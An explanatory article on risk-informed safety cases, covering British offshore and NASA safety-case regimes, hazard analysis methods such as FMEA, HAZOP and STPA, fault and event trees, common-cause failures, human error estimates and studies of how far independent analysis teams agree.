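# Risk-informed safety cases: how failure data, hazard analysis and reliability models set performance commitments

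## What a risk-informed safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. British law requires one from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil and gas platforms, and NASA has adopted the idea for space flight. A risk-informed safety case includes an analysis of the ways an accident could happen and how likely each is. Its readers are the people who decide whether a system may go into use, such as a regulator or the head of a space programme.

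Decision-makers need an argument for safety because nobody can directly demonstrate a very small accident probability. An engineer can show that a vehicle reaches a certain speed, or that a crane holds a certain load, by running the machine and measuring. *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) explains why this does not work for very small accident probabilities. One successful launch proves only that a rocket's reliability is not zero. To show that the chance of losing a rocket is below one in a thousand, an operator would need thousands of launches without a loss, and would have to assume that the rocket and its surroundings stayed the same throughout. The decision to put a crew on board comes long before that. The decision-maker can instead have indirect evidence (tests of parts, records of similar equipment, analyses of the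 design) and an account of what that evidence supports and where it is weak.

### Claims, evidence and argument

Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, take the elements of a safety case from a method that Bishop and Bloomfield presented at a British symposium in 1998. A claim is a statement about the system, such as that the probability of a certain accident is low. Evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as operating history, redundancy in the design or analysis results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

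A hypothetical gas tank shows how the elements fit together. The hazard, a condition that can cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment, is the compressed gas in the tank. A controller keeps the pressure within limits. If the controller fails and the pressure rises, two relief valves should open, and either valve alone can prevent a burst. The operator claims that the chance of a burst is below one in a million per year.

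The evidence comes from maintenance records. Controllers of this type have failed five times in 50 years of combined service, so their failure rate, the expected number of failures per unit of time, is 0.1 per year. Valves of this type have failed to open twice in 2,000 tests, so their failure probability, the chance that a component fails each time it is needed, is one in 1,000.

The argument joins these figures. The accident begins with the controller's failure (the initiating event) and ends in a burst only if neither valve opens. If the valves fail independently of each other, both stay shut once in a million demands:

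1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Multiplying this by 0.1 controller failures per year gives one burst in ten million years, so the claim holds by a factor of ten.

A reviewer then learns that the same crew services both valves on the same day with the same grease. Suppose one valve failure in twenty has a cause that disables both valves at once. Both would then stay shut about once in 20,000 demands, the frequency of a burst would rise to about one in 200,000 years, and the claim would be false. The maintenance records were accurate, but to get from them to the claim, the operator wrongly assumed that the valves fail independently. Writing the argument out in full gives an outsider a chance to find a mistake like this.

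### From British regulation to NASA

Safety cases grew out of a change in how Britain regulated dangerous work. Many older rules prescribed precise precautions. Those for power presses, for instance, required an appointed person to test every safety device after each setting of the tools. In 1972, an inquiry under Lord Robens favoured a different approach. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) sets out the principles of that approach: those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, regulations should set goals and let those responsible choose how to meet them, and precautions should go as far as is reasonably practicable.

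After a series of disasters, more industries had to apply these principles in writing. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical release at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive. British regulations of 1984 required manufacturers to write a safety report on the major accidents their sites could cause. Nuclear operators, who must produce safety cases as a condition of their licences, have done so for even longer.

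The offshore industry stayed outside this development until 6 July 1988, when leaking hydrocarbons caught fire and exploded on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. His report also made recommendations on quantified risk assessment (QRA), the numerical estimation of accident risks. *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992) outlined these recommendations for the industry. According to HSE, the first offshore Safety Case Regulations followed in November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993.

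It is an offence to operate an offshore installation without a safety case that HSE has accepted. Acceptance also makes the precautions described in the case legally binding, and Wilkinson notes that operating in any other way is an offence. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) describes a later reform that ended the original requirement to write a new case every three years. A single case now covers an installation from the start of operations to its dismantling, with a thorough review every five years, and HSE must accept any material change before the operator makes it.

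NASA came to the safety case later and for partly different reasons. Its engineers had traditionally identified hazards and controlled them one at a time, which didn't show the total risk that remained or whether one subsystem could upset another. The agency also expected to buy more of its flights to low Earth orbit from private companies, and wanted to hold them to a level of safety without dictating their designs. NASA (2011) presented a new framework in the first volume of its *System Safety Handbook*, and NASA (2014) gave guidance on applying it in the second. British experience also influenced this work. Youngblood, Everett and Dezfuli (2022), in *Application of Objectives-Driven Assurance Cases to System Development*, credit reviews of Piper Alpha, among other writing on safety cases, for their emphasis on management.

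The handbook was more a plan than a record of practice, and it estimated that the change from existing methods would take perhaps ten years. The few people who wrote it also wrote much of the literature explaining the risk-informed safety case, so agreement among these papers is weak evidence that the method works. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues now use the wider term "assurance case", which covers a mission's success as well as its safety (*Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*, 2025).

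### What "risk-informed" adds

NASA defines a risk-informed safety case in nearly the same words as any other safety case. The argument and its evidence must make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe enough, or will be once it is finished, for a particular use and environment. The term "risk-informed" adds a duty to look for danger. People who set out to show that their system is safe tend to favour evidence that agrees with them (confirmation bias). To counter this, NASA has analysts search for scenarios in which the system fails and also argue that the system is safe despite what they found.

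Wilkinson gives an example of what such a search can find. An operator had modified a 1970s platform to take an additional pipeline from another field. While preparing the safety case, the operator's staff realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, so a break there would have had major consequences. The repair cost about £6 million. Wilkinson advocates safety cases and chose a favourable example, but it shows that an operator can run a plant for years without noticing a serious hazard.

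NASA also wants the case to argue that analysts have identified all the credible scenarios that carry a significant risk. Analysts can show that they searched thoroughly, but they can't show that they found every such scenario. NASA therefore separates known risk from unknown and underappreciated risk, which comes from scenarios that analysts have missed or whose risk they have underestimated. It expects the limits on known risk to leave room for this additional risk.

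"Risk-informed" describes the decision as well as the analysis. In NASA's framework, the case informs the decision to accept a risk but does not constrain it. Youngblood and Dezfuli argue that approving any system whose estimated risk falls below a limit is too simplistic, because every estimate depends on assumptions that the decision-maker may have good reason to doubt. In the tank example, the first estimate passed easily but was wrong by a factor of about fifty. A decision-maker with discretion can refuse a system whose estimate meets the limit, or ask for more tests. The same discretion allows an official to accept a system with a poor case, and the handbook explicitly leaves NASA that freedom. The written case at least lets others see afterwards what the official knew.

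### Who argues and who judges

In NASA's terms, the provider is the organisation that builds a system or delivers a service, and the acquirer is the NASA organisation that commissions the work. The provider has to make the system safe and write the case. The acquirer sets the safety requirements, evaluates the case and decides whether to accept the risk. A provider that hires a subcontractor is also the acquirer of the subcontractor's work. In the British offshore regime, the platform's operator prepares the safety case and HSE judges it.

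The provider has to make the safety case because it knows the system best. Wilkinson observes that a regulator can never be on site all the time and cannot match the operator's knowledge of the installation. This gap in knowledge is also the main weakness of the arrangement, since the regulator depends heavily on what the provider discloses. British inspectors therefore compare the installation with its safety case, and often find differences. Some safety cases were poor even though the installation was well managed, while others made conditions at a poor installation look better than they were.

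Another difficulty with NASA's arrangement is that the acquirer wants the system. A NASA programme that rejects a spacecraft gives up or delays its own mission, whereas HSE loses nothing if a platform stays closed. The handbook's safeguard is an independent evaluation team of subject experts and people who know the system well, whose job includes looking for flaws in the argument.

Dezfuli and colleagues divide the claim that a system is safe enough into two parts. The provider argues that the risk from known scenarios is within a required limit. The acquirer argues, to the organisation above it, that this limit is strict enough to allow for unknown and underappreciated risk. If the acquirer allows too little for that risk, the provider can meet its requirement while the actual risk is too high.

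### Two tests of adequate safety

NASA regards a system as adequately safe if it meets a minimum tolerable level of safety and is as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP).

The minimum tolerable level is the point below which the risk of harm is too high to justify the mission. Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood (2022), in *Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework*, derive it by comparing the possible harm with the benefits of success, so it differs between missions. It need not be a number. An acquirer could ask that a mission be at least as safe as earlier missions of the same type. The provider could then use the improvements it has made to argue that the mission meets this level, without knowing the exact risk of the new mission or the earlier ones.

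For crewed flight, NASA sets two numerical safety levels, because new systems usually become safer as engineers find and correct their faults. The safety threshold is the highest probability of harm that NASA will tolerate when a system first goes into operation. The safety goal is the lower probability it expects once the system has operated long enough for engineers to uncover and correct the significant unknown and underappreciated risks. Both refer to the actual risk from all sources, only part of which a model can capture. In the rules that Dezfuli and colleagues discuss, NASA set no timetable for moving from the threshold to the goal, but required programmes to keep improving safety until they met the goal.

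The ASARP test compares a design with its alternatives. A system passes if any further gain in safety would take too much money or time, or sacrifice too much technical performance. The test resembles the British legal standard of "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the expense that a regulator can reasonably demand grows with the risk. If the tank's operator could fit a third valve of a different make for a small sum, the tank fails the ASARP test without it, even if the tank already meets the minimum level of safety. This is because Dezfuli and colleagues consider it ethically problematic to accept a level of safety that someone could easily improve.

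A system can also fail if its risk is still above the tolerable maximum after its designers have done everything practicable to reduce it. NASA classes this as an inherently unsafe type of system. Without the minimum level of safety, a provider could defend any risk by showing that reducing it would be expensive.

ASARP remains a matter of judgement because it has no sharp boundary and reviewers can compare a design only with alternatives already identified. Everett and colleagues suggest that a provider should at least follow established good practice or show that it has met the purpose of that practice in another way.

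### From hazards to commitments and back

A safety case depends on reliability figures that someone has to achieve in practice. Youngblood and Dezfuli write that data from other equipment are not "constants of nature", and that a provider who enters a small failure probability in a model is claiming an engineering accomplishment. They recommend that engineers use the model to work out how reliable each part must be to stay below the highest tolerable risk, as well as to calculate risk from failure probabilities.

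For the tank, the sequence starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the system could cause harm. Its results go into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists the accident scenarios, estimates the probability of each and adds up the probabilities. Analysts correct the model using failure records and past anomalies, which in this case reveal the shared maintenance. The operator can then see what would bring the risk of a burst back below one in a million per year. Either valves that fail once in 6,000 demands or a controller that fails once in 60 years would be enough.

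Suppose the operator chooses better valves. The figure of one in 6,000 becomes a performance commitment, a level the operator undertakes to reach and maintain, and it determines which valves to buy and how often to test them. The operator then checks the commitment against service experience. If the valves fail once in 2,000 demands, or if one sticks in a way the model does not include, the operator has to correct the fault and reopen the case.

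## Hazard analysis and what it misses

A safety case can address only hazards that someone has identified. Among the main methods of hazard analysis, some start from a part that breaks, some from a flow that goes wrong, and some from a command that makes the system unsafe.

A hypothetical cooling system shows how the methods differ. A tank holds a chemical that gives off heat, and the tank will burst if it gets too hot. One of two pumps sends cold water through a coil in the tank while the other stands idle. A control program switches between the pumps every Monday so that they wear evenly. If the water flow falls, a sensor sets off an alarm and an operator starts the other pump.

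### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's individual parts and works upwards. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2025) traces it to a military procedure from 1949. As Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) describe in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, an analyst divides the system into components, notes each one's purpose, and lists the ways it could fail (its failure modes), with the cause and effect of each. The analyst then scores the failures and proposes countermeasures.

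For the cooling system, one entry would be a burnt-out motor in the running pump. The flow falls, the alarm sounds and the operator starts the other pump. Another would be a flow sensor stuck at its normal reading, which has no effect until a pump stops and no alarm sounds. A power cut that stops both pumps would be a third entry, but only if the analyst had listed the power supply as a component.

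FMEA covers parts thoroughly, but only one failure at a time. In the second example, the tank overheats only if the sensor sticks and a pump also stops. Analysts look for such cases with fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine.

In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts usually rate each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to get a "risk priority number". *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that this multiplication is invalid because the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. On ten-point scales, a failure rated 3, 8 and 8 gets the same number, 192, as one rated 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first failure's number but only 24 to the second's.

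### Hazard and operability studies

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the flows in a plant. According to AIChE, the method goes back to 1963, when three people at the British company ICI met regularly for several months to examine the design of a phenol plant. Today a team of five or six specialists usually reviews the design with a leader. For each flow, they use guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to imagine a departure from what the designers intended, then ask what could cause it and what would follow.

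With "no flow", the team might realise that both pumps draw water through the same inlet, so if debris blocks it, switching pumps won't help. With "reverse flow", they might consider the one-way valve at each pump. If the idle pump's valve sticks open, water from the running pump can flow back through the idle one instead of through the coil. "As well as", which means something extra happens alongside the intended flow, might suggest that the coil could corrode and let the chemical into the water.

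The guide words only prompt the team, who must still think of the causes. Primatech, a commercial firm, warns that teams will probably miss important deviations if they work by rote from a standard list.

### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) since 2004. It treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts first decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They examine every command in the diagram and ask whether it could be dangerous in any of four ways:

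- the controller does not give the command when the system needs it;
- the controller gives it when it is unsafe;
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about.

One command in the cooling system is "stop the running pump". Suppose a technician has closed the valves around the second, idle pump for routine service. The program stops the running pump and sends a start command to the second pump, but no water flows. The control room display shows the second pump as running because the program has sent that command, so the operator may mistake the alarm for a sensor fault.

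The program did what its specification required, and the technician followed the service procedure. An FMEA of the components could easily omit this scenario because no component failed. A HAZOP team might find it through "no flow" if someone on the team knows how the Monday changeover works. An STPA analyst would come to it directly and could write a new requirement that the program must restart the first pump if the flow does not return within a few seconds.

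### What the safety case takes from the analysis

Hazard analysis supplies the risk model with initiating events and the barriers that keep them from causing harm. It also identifies safety-critical items, which are components, programs or human tasks whose failure could cause serious harm or remove a defence against it. NASA has providers designate these items during design and monitor them for the rest of the system's life. Finally, the analysis reveals assumptions that someone has to keep true.

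| Method | Initiating event | Barrier | Safety-critical item | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The running pump's motor burns out | Operator starts the other pump | Flow sensor | Staff test the sensor often enough to find it stuck |
| HAZOP | Debris blocks the shared inlet | Operator clears the inlet after the alarm | Water inlet | The tank heats slowly enough to leave time for this |
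| STPA | The program switches to a pump that is out of service | Program restarts the first pump | Changeover program | The flow signal reaches the program within seconds |

In a large system, separate analyses of each subsystem can miss initiating events whose effects spread from one subsystem to another. NASA gives the example of a false signal that makes one subsystem spray liquid, which damages another. Its handbook recommends starting with the whole system. Analysts list every planned and unplanned movement of matter and energy, identify the subsystems each could affect, and only then decide which detailed analyses they need.

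### How far separate analyses agree

Two competent teams can use the same method and list different hazards, which suggests that the method does not reliably find all the important ones. In 2009, two teams in one English hospital trust carried out separate failure mode and effects analyses of the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were common to both. The teams also scored the failures so differently that they would have set different priorities.

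*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients who take the anticoagulant warfarin. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, worked with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours and found 72 risks. The other used a "what if" brainstorming method for two hours and found 61. Only 17 of the 61 fully matched a risk on the FMEA list, 11 partially matched one and 33 had no match. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue, and the "what if" group had fully identified none of them.

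A method zoologists devised to count animals can use this overlap to estimate roughly how many risks both groups missed. If partial matches count as half, the FMEA group found 37% of the risks on the other list. If it also found 37% of all the risks in the clinic, its 72 risks imply a total of about 195. Potts and colleagues used a more exact formula and got 190. Together the two groups found about 110 different risks, so both would have missed roughly 80.

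This estimate assumes that the groups searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. Both groups probably noticed the obvious risks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. The estimate could also be too large, because two people can describe one risk in such different words that it is counted twice. The two researchers who matched the lists agreed only moderately at first.

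Comparisons of STPA with older methods have had mixed results. Sulaman and colleagues analysed a car's collision avoidance system, with one researcher using FMEA and another using STPA. FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA identified 22. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 broader STPA hazards, leaving 8 that only FMEA found and 11 that only STPA found. FMEA did about as well as STPA on software, although STPA gave more detailed causes. Neither analysis found a hazard caused by human error, perhaps because the system needs little human input.

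STPA did better in an experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups, each of which applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system). On average, STPA produced 44% of the students' software safety requirements, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. But STPA took 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA, so it produced only about 10% more requirements per minute. The percentages add up to 100, which suggests that the researchers did not look for requirements that several techniques had found. Each average comes from only three group sessions, and the students had little experience of safety analysis.

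### Checking the lists against accidents

Another way to test a hazard list is to compare it with incidents that have occurred. Shebl and colleagues compared the two antibiotic FMEAs with 22 incidents that staff had reported between January 2006 and January 2009. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of the incidents and missed it in the other 9. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The incidents happened before the analyses, so the teams could have found the missed failures in the trust's own database.

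Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. They judged which of the contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified. Overall, the methods would have found 55% of the factors, including 66% of physical causes, 49% of human causes and 33% of causes in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misreadings of the plant's state were the hardest to find. The researchers were judging analyses that nobody had carried out, and they already knew what had happened, so the true figures may well be lower.

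Other reports also describe this weakness on maintenance. Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, estimate that most analyses of chemical plants address less than 10% of the hazards during start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. They work for a consultancy in this field, so they have an interest in finding fault, but teams do tend to study a plant in its normal state. An analyst who did this with the cooling system would overlook what happens when a pump is out for service.

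Every team can also miss a hazard that falls outside the scope of the analysis. In the warfarin service, earlier investigations had found that poor communication with family doctors and other services was a major problem. Both groups largely missed it because their diagram showed only tasks under the clinic's control.

None of these studies can show what share of all hazards a method finds, because nobody has the complete list. Two teams may agree because they overlooked the same hazards. Incident records contain only events that have already happened and that staff chose to report, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. Most of the counts also give a trivial hazard the same weight as a deadly one, and a longer list may divide the same hazards more finely. Taylor's *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (1981) set a more achievable standard, that analysts should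 know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. They can state those limits in the safety case, where a reviewer can check them.

The practical lesson is to search more than once, with different people and methods, and to read the incident records before starting.

### Software, human control and probabilities

The case for STPA rests on how modern systems fail. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that software contributes to accidents by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe, usually because they misunderstood what the system required. It does not wear out or stop at random as a pump does. Operators now mostly supervise automation, and they make mistakes because they are confused about the system's state.

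NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999, probably because its software interpreted a false signal from the landing gear as a touchdown and shut off the braking engines. NASA's handbook attributes most software failures to faults in design or specification. A second copy of the same program would have the same faults, and the handbook notes that redundancy has generally not helped.

STPA has also reportedly found hazards that other methods missed. Kim describes, in lecture slides, its use on a US missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analyses. Two people working for three months found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite a comparison by Leveson and colleagues in which STPA found hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the industry's usual process had omitted. But Leveson, who co-wrote the aircraft comparison,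 invented STPA, and the missile analysts were searching a system that others had already analysed. The warfarin study suggests that a second search by almost any method will find something new. The evidence is therefore stronger for adding STPA to the older methods than for replacing them with it.

The main objection to STPA in a risk-informed safety case is that it yields no probabilities. Sulaman and colleagues note that it also has no step for ranking hazards. Leveson does not regard this as a defect, because she defines risk by how well the controls keep a system within safe limits, not by the probability of failure. But an official who must compare a system with a numerical safety limit, or choose which of 22 hazards to fix first, needs some idea of how likely each hazard is.

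Analysts can often estimate a scenario's probability after STPA has identified it. The changeover program's error occurs whenever the idle pump is out of service on a Monday, so its frequency depends on how often that happens. If the pump is out of service 1% of the time, 52 changeovers a year will interrupt the cooling about once every two years. If the operator misreads the alarm one time in ten, the tank will overheat about once in 20 years. Maintenance records provide the pump figure, but the operator figure is harder to support because operators seldom face this situation and few records of it exist.

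NASA's handbook describes a similar approach, the Context-based Software Risk Model. Analysts identify the software functions that a mission depends on and add their possible failures, such as a control setting that is too high, to a conventional risk model. NASA prefers to estimate the probabilities from tests designed around the scenarios in the model. It accepts data from other systems only when it has none from the system itself.

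## Risk models and how they are calculated

Analysts build a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) from the results of the hazard analysis. The nuclear industry has used such models since the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report. Chemical and offshore companies usually call such a model a quantitative risk assessment (QRA).

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree begins with an initiating event and branches wherever a safety system or a person can succeed or fail. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome, such as a safe shutdown or an explosion. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (Cross and Youngblood, 2018) includes an event tree for a "kick", a surge of oil or gas into a well during drilling. If the crew notice the kick in time, they close a seal around the drill pipe. If the seal fails, they close a set of rams around the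 pipe, and if those fail too, they use blades that cut through the pipe and shut the well. If the blades fail, they can only try a remotely operated vehicle, then a cap, then a relief well, and more oil escapes at each stage.

To find the frequency of a path, analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each success or failure along the way. Each probability has to account for the earlier events on the path. For example, a blowout preventer's blades cannot cut the joints of the drill string, so their probability of failure depends on which part of the string is between them.

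Most safety systems fail too rarely for analysts to estimate their failure probability from counts alone, so analysts calculate it from the failure probabilities of the parts. A fault tree has the system's failure at the top and its causes below. The analyst joins causes with an "OR" gate if any one of them is enough to produce the event above, and with an "AND" gate if all must occur together. The analyst breaks the causes down to events for which there are data, such as a pump failing to start, and then uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that disable the system.

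### A protection system with two trains

A hypothetical chemical reactor overheats 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. A protection system should then flood it with cold water. The system has two redundant trains, each with a pump and a valve, and either train can cool the reactor on its own. If both fail, there is an accident. The plant must have fewer than 10⁻⁴ accidents a year (one in 10,000 years).

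Each train fails with probability p = 0.01 per demand, of which the pump contributes 0.006 and the valve 0.004. Five percent of these failures are common-cause, meaning they disable the same part in both trains at once. The other 95% are independent.

The system therefore fails in two ways. Each train can fail for its own reason, with probability 0.95p × 0.95p, or a shared cause can disable both, with probability 0.05p:

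0.95² p² + 0.05 p = 0.00009 + 0.00050 = 5.9 × 10⁻⁴

Multiplying by 0.1 demands a year gives 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, or one in about 17,000 years. The estimate is within the limit. The minimal cut sets show where the risk comes from:

| Combination of failures | Probability per demand | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause disables both pumps | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 51% |
| Shared cause disables both valves | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 34% |
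| One train's pump and the other's valve fail independently | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7% |
| Both pumps fail independently | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% |
| Both valves fail independently | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2% |

Common causes account for only 5% of each train's failures but 85% of the system's. An analyst who ignored them would calculate one accident in 100,000 years and understate the accident frequency by a factor of about six. Adding a third identical train would reduce the system's failure probability only from 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, because a shared cause would disable all three. Halving the share of common-cause failures, perhaps by having different crews service the two trains, would reduce it to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴.

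### Common-cause failures

The beta-factor model splits component failures into independent and common-cause failures, and beta is the common-cause share. Engineers estimate beta from failure records. In an example from Cross and Youngblood's guide, 100 components failed independently and three events each disabled two components. Six of the 106 component failures were common-cause, so beta is 5.7%.

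For a rough first analysis of a pair like the two trains, Cross and Youngblood suggest a beta of 5% if staff test the components at different times and 10% if they test them together. With a beta of 10%, the protection system would have 1.08 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, just above the limit, so whether it passes can depend on the test schedule.

The effect grows with the number of components. In the guide's example, three pumps each fail once in 10,000 missions. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a trillion missions, but the guide puts the chance of a shared failure at seven in a million missions.

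Nine countries pool their nuclear plants' records of common-cause failures, in which one cause impairs at least two similar components, because these events are so rare. Their database held 2,197 such events by 2026, according to *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026). In 173 of them, every redundant component failed. That is about one complete failure per 1,200 years of service for a group of components, although the rate for emergency diesel generators is one per 200 years.

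The main causes of complete failures were human actions in design or operation, not manufacturing defects. Records for newer equipment are still limited. Digital control systems have only ten recorded events, but five were complete failures. Chatri and colleagues also list nine events that spread between different types of component, which a beta factor for identical parts does not cover.

### Human error

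Suppose an operator can drain the reactor by hand if both trains fail. If the operator fails one time in ten, the accident frequency drops to 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ a year, a tenfold reduction that depends on a single human error probability.

Analysts have developed more than 60 methods for estimating the probability of human error. In most, the analyst divides a task into steps and judges how training, time pressure, instructions and displays affect each one. George Apostolakis, a risk analyst at MIT, regards the standard handbook as adequate for routine work such as maintenance. But he concedes in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003) that models deal poorly with mistakes during an accident, especially when a crew does something that makes matters worse. They also leave out the improvised actions by which crews sometimes save a plant.

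Data can improve estimates of human error when people practise the task. NASA's analysts corrected their estimate of crew error during the space shuttle's return using records of landings and simulator sessions. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues put the chance that such an error would destroy the shuttle at 1 in 1,220 per mission, about 7% of the total risk. The reactor's operator would need the drain only once in 17,000 years, so any useful data would have to come from a simulator.

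Human errors can also depend on earlier failures. If the maintenance mistake that disabled both trains also disabled the temperature display, the operator might fail half the time instead of one time in ten. If that failure rate applied to every demand, the accident frequency would be 3 × 10⁻⁵, five times the first estimate.

### Carrying uncertainty through to the result

Nobody knows p or beta exactly, so analysts describe each with a probability distribution. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every input from its distribution, calculates the accident frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution for the frequency.

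A small version needs only nine calculations. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02, and beta is equally likely to be 2%, 5% or 10%. The protection system's accidents per 100,000 years would be:

| | Beta 2% | Beta 5% | Beta 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.005 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| p = 0.01 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| p = 0.02 | 7.8 | 13.6 | 23.2 |

The average of 8.2 is below the limit of 10, but three of the nine results are above it, so on these assumptions there is a one-in-three chance that the system is too dangerous. A regulator therefore has to say whether the limit applies to the central estimate, the average or some more cautious figure. The operator can narrow the range of results by collecting failure records and using them to update p.

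For the shuttle, Hamlin and colleagues calculated an average risk of losing the vehicle and crew of 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. Small meteoroids and orbital debris accounted for 31% of that risk, the largest share.

This kind of range covers uncertainty in the inputs, but not scenarios that analysts left out or faults in the model's structure. The inputs can also change by more than analysts expect. When NASA's team reviewed its data for this version, it roughly doubled its estimate for a common-cause failure of the shuttle's auxiliary power units. It also found it could not justify its earlier probabilities for a cracked turbine wheel, and that scenario moved into the top ten.

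### How far independent teams agree

Having several teams assess the same plant separately can show whether analysts' ranges are wide enough. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a project in which seven European teams did this for an ammonia storage site between 1998 and 2001. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams shared documents and a single site visit, then used their own methods and data. They all assessed the same 11 accidents so that their results could be compared. Six teams calculated frequencies, while the seventh counted the independent barriers that would have to fail for each accident to happen.

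The six teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by a factor of up to 25,000. For the rupture of one pipe, the lowest estimate was once in 50 million years and the highest once in 2,500 years. Some of the variation came from misunderstandings about the plant. The teams assumed this pipe was anywhere from 10 to 900 metres long, and one thought it was in use for 20 hours a year while others thought it was in constant use. The teams also considered different causes of failure, and took their failure rates from different databases or chose different figures from the same one.

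The coordinators then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. For the five pipe ruptures, the highest estimate was now between 6 and 44 times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences were mostly a factor of 10 to 100, except for the arm that unloads trucks. In their own figures, however, the estimates still differed by a factor of about 600 for the ship's unloading arm and more than 3,000 for the rupture of a truck's tank, where the teams' estimates had been closer before the recalculation.

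For the truck's unloading arm, the teams' estimates differed by a factor of 14,000. One team considered four causes of this accident, including the truck moving off unintentionally. It found data only for mechanical rupture and had to guess the rest, and these guesses accounted for most of its estimate. The coordinators treated the estimate as exceptionally pessimistic. But a team that leaves out a cause because it has no data will be too optimistic, and the exercise could not show which estimate was closest to the truth.

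Estimates of the harm varied widely too. One team calculated that gas from a ruptured ship's tank would kill 1% of people at a distance of 65 metres, while two others put that distance at 10 kilometres. The teams' assumptions about how much of the spilled ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. They also defined "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that the whole tank would vanish at once, and others that the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid.

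The six teams agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All of them rated the rupture of a truck's tank least likely, and four rated a failure of the ship's unloading arm most likely. The team that counted barriers got nearly the opposite result because it did not consider how strong each barrier was.

These differences would affect planning decisions. A planner trying to keep homes out of the area where the yearly risk of death exceeds one in 100,000 would draw a circle with a radius of 125 metres using one team's results and 1,310 metres using another's. All six teams agreed that the site exceeded the Dutch limit for accidents with many deaths. The coordinators had placed a dense fictional population nearby, which put the risk so far above the limit that the teams' differences did not change this conclusion.

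The teams had little contact with the plant's staff, so results may differ less in ordinary analyses. But earlier exercises on nuclear plants had also been difficult. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews the four run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In one, ten teams studied the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). Another involved fifteen teams from eleven countries (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). Those teams divided the operators' work into tasks so differently that the organisers needed three rounds before they could compare the results.

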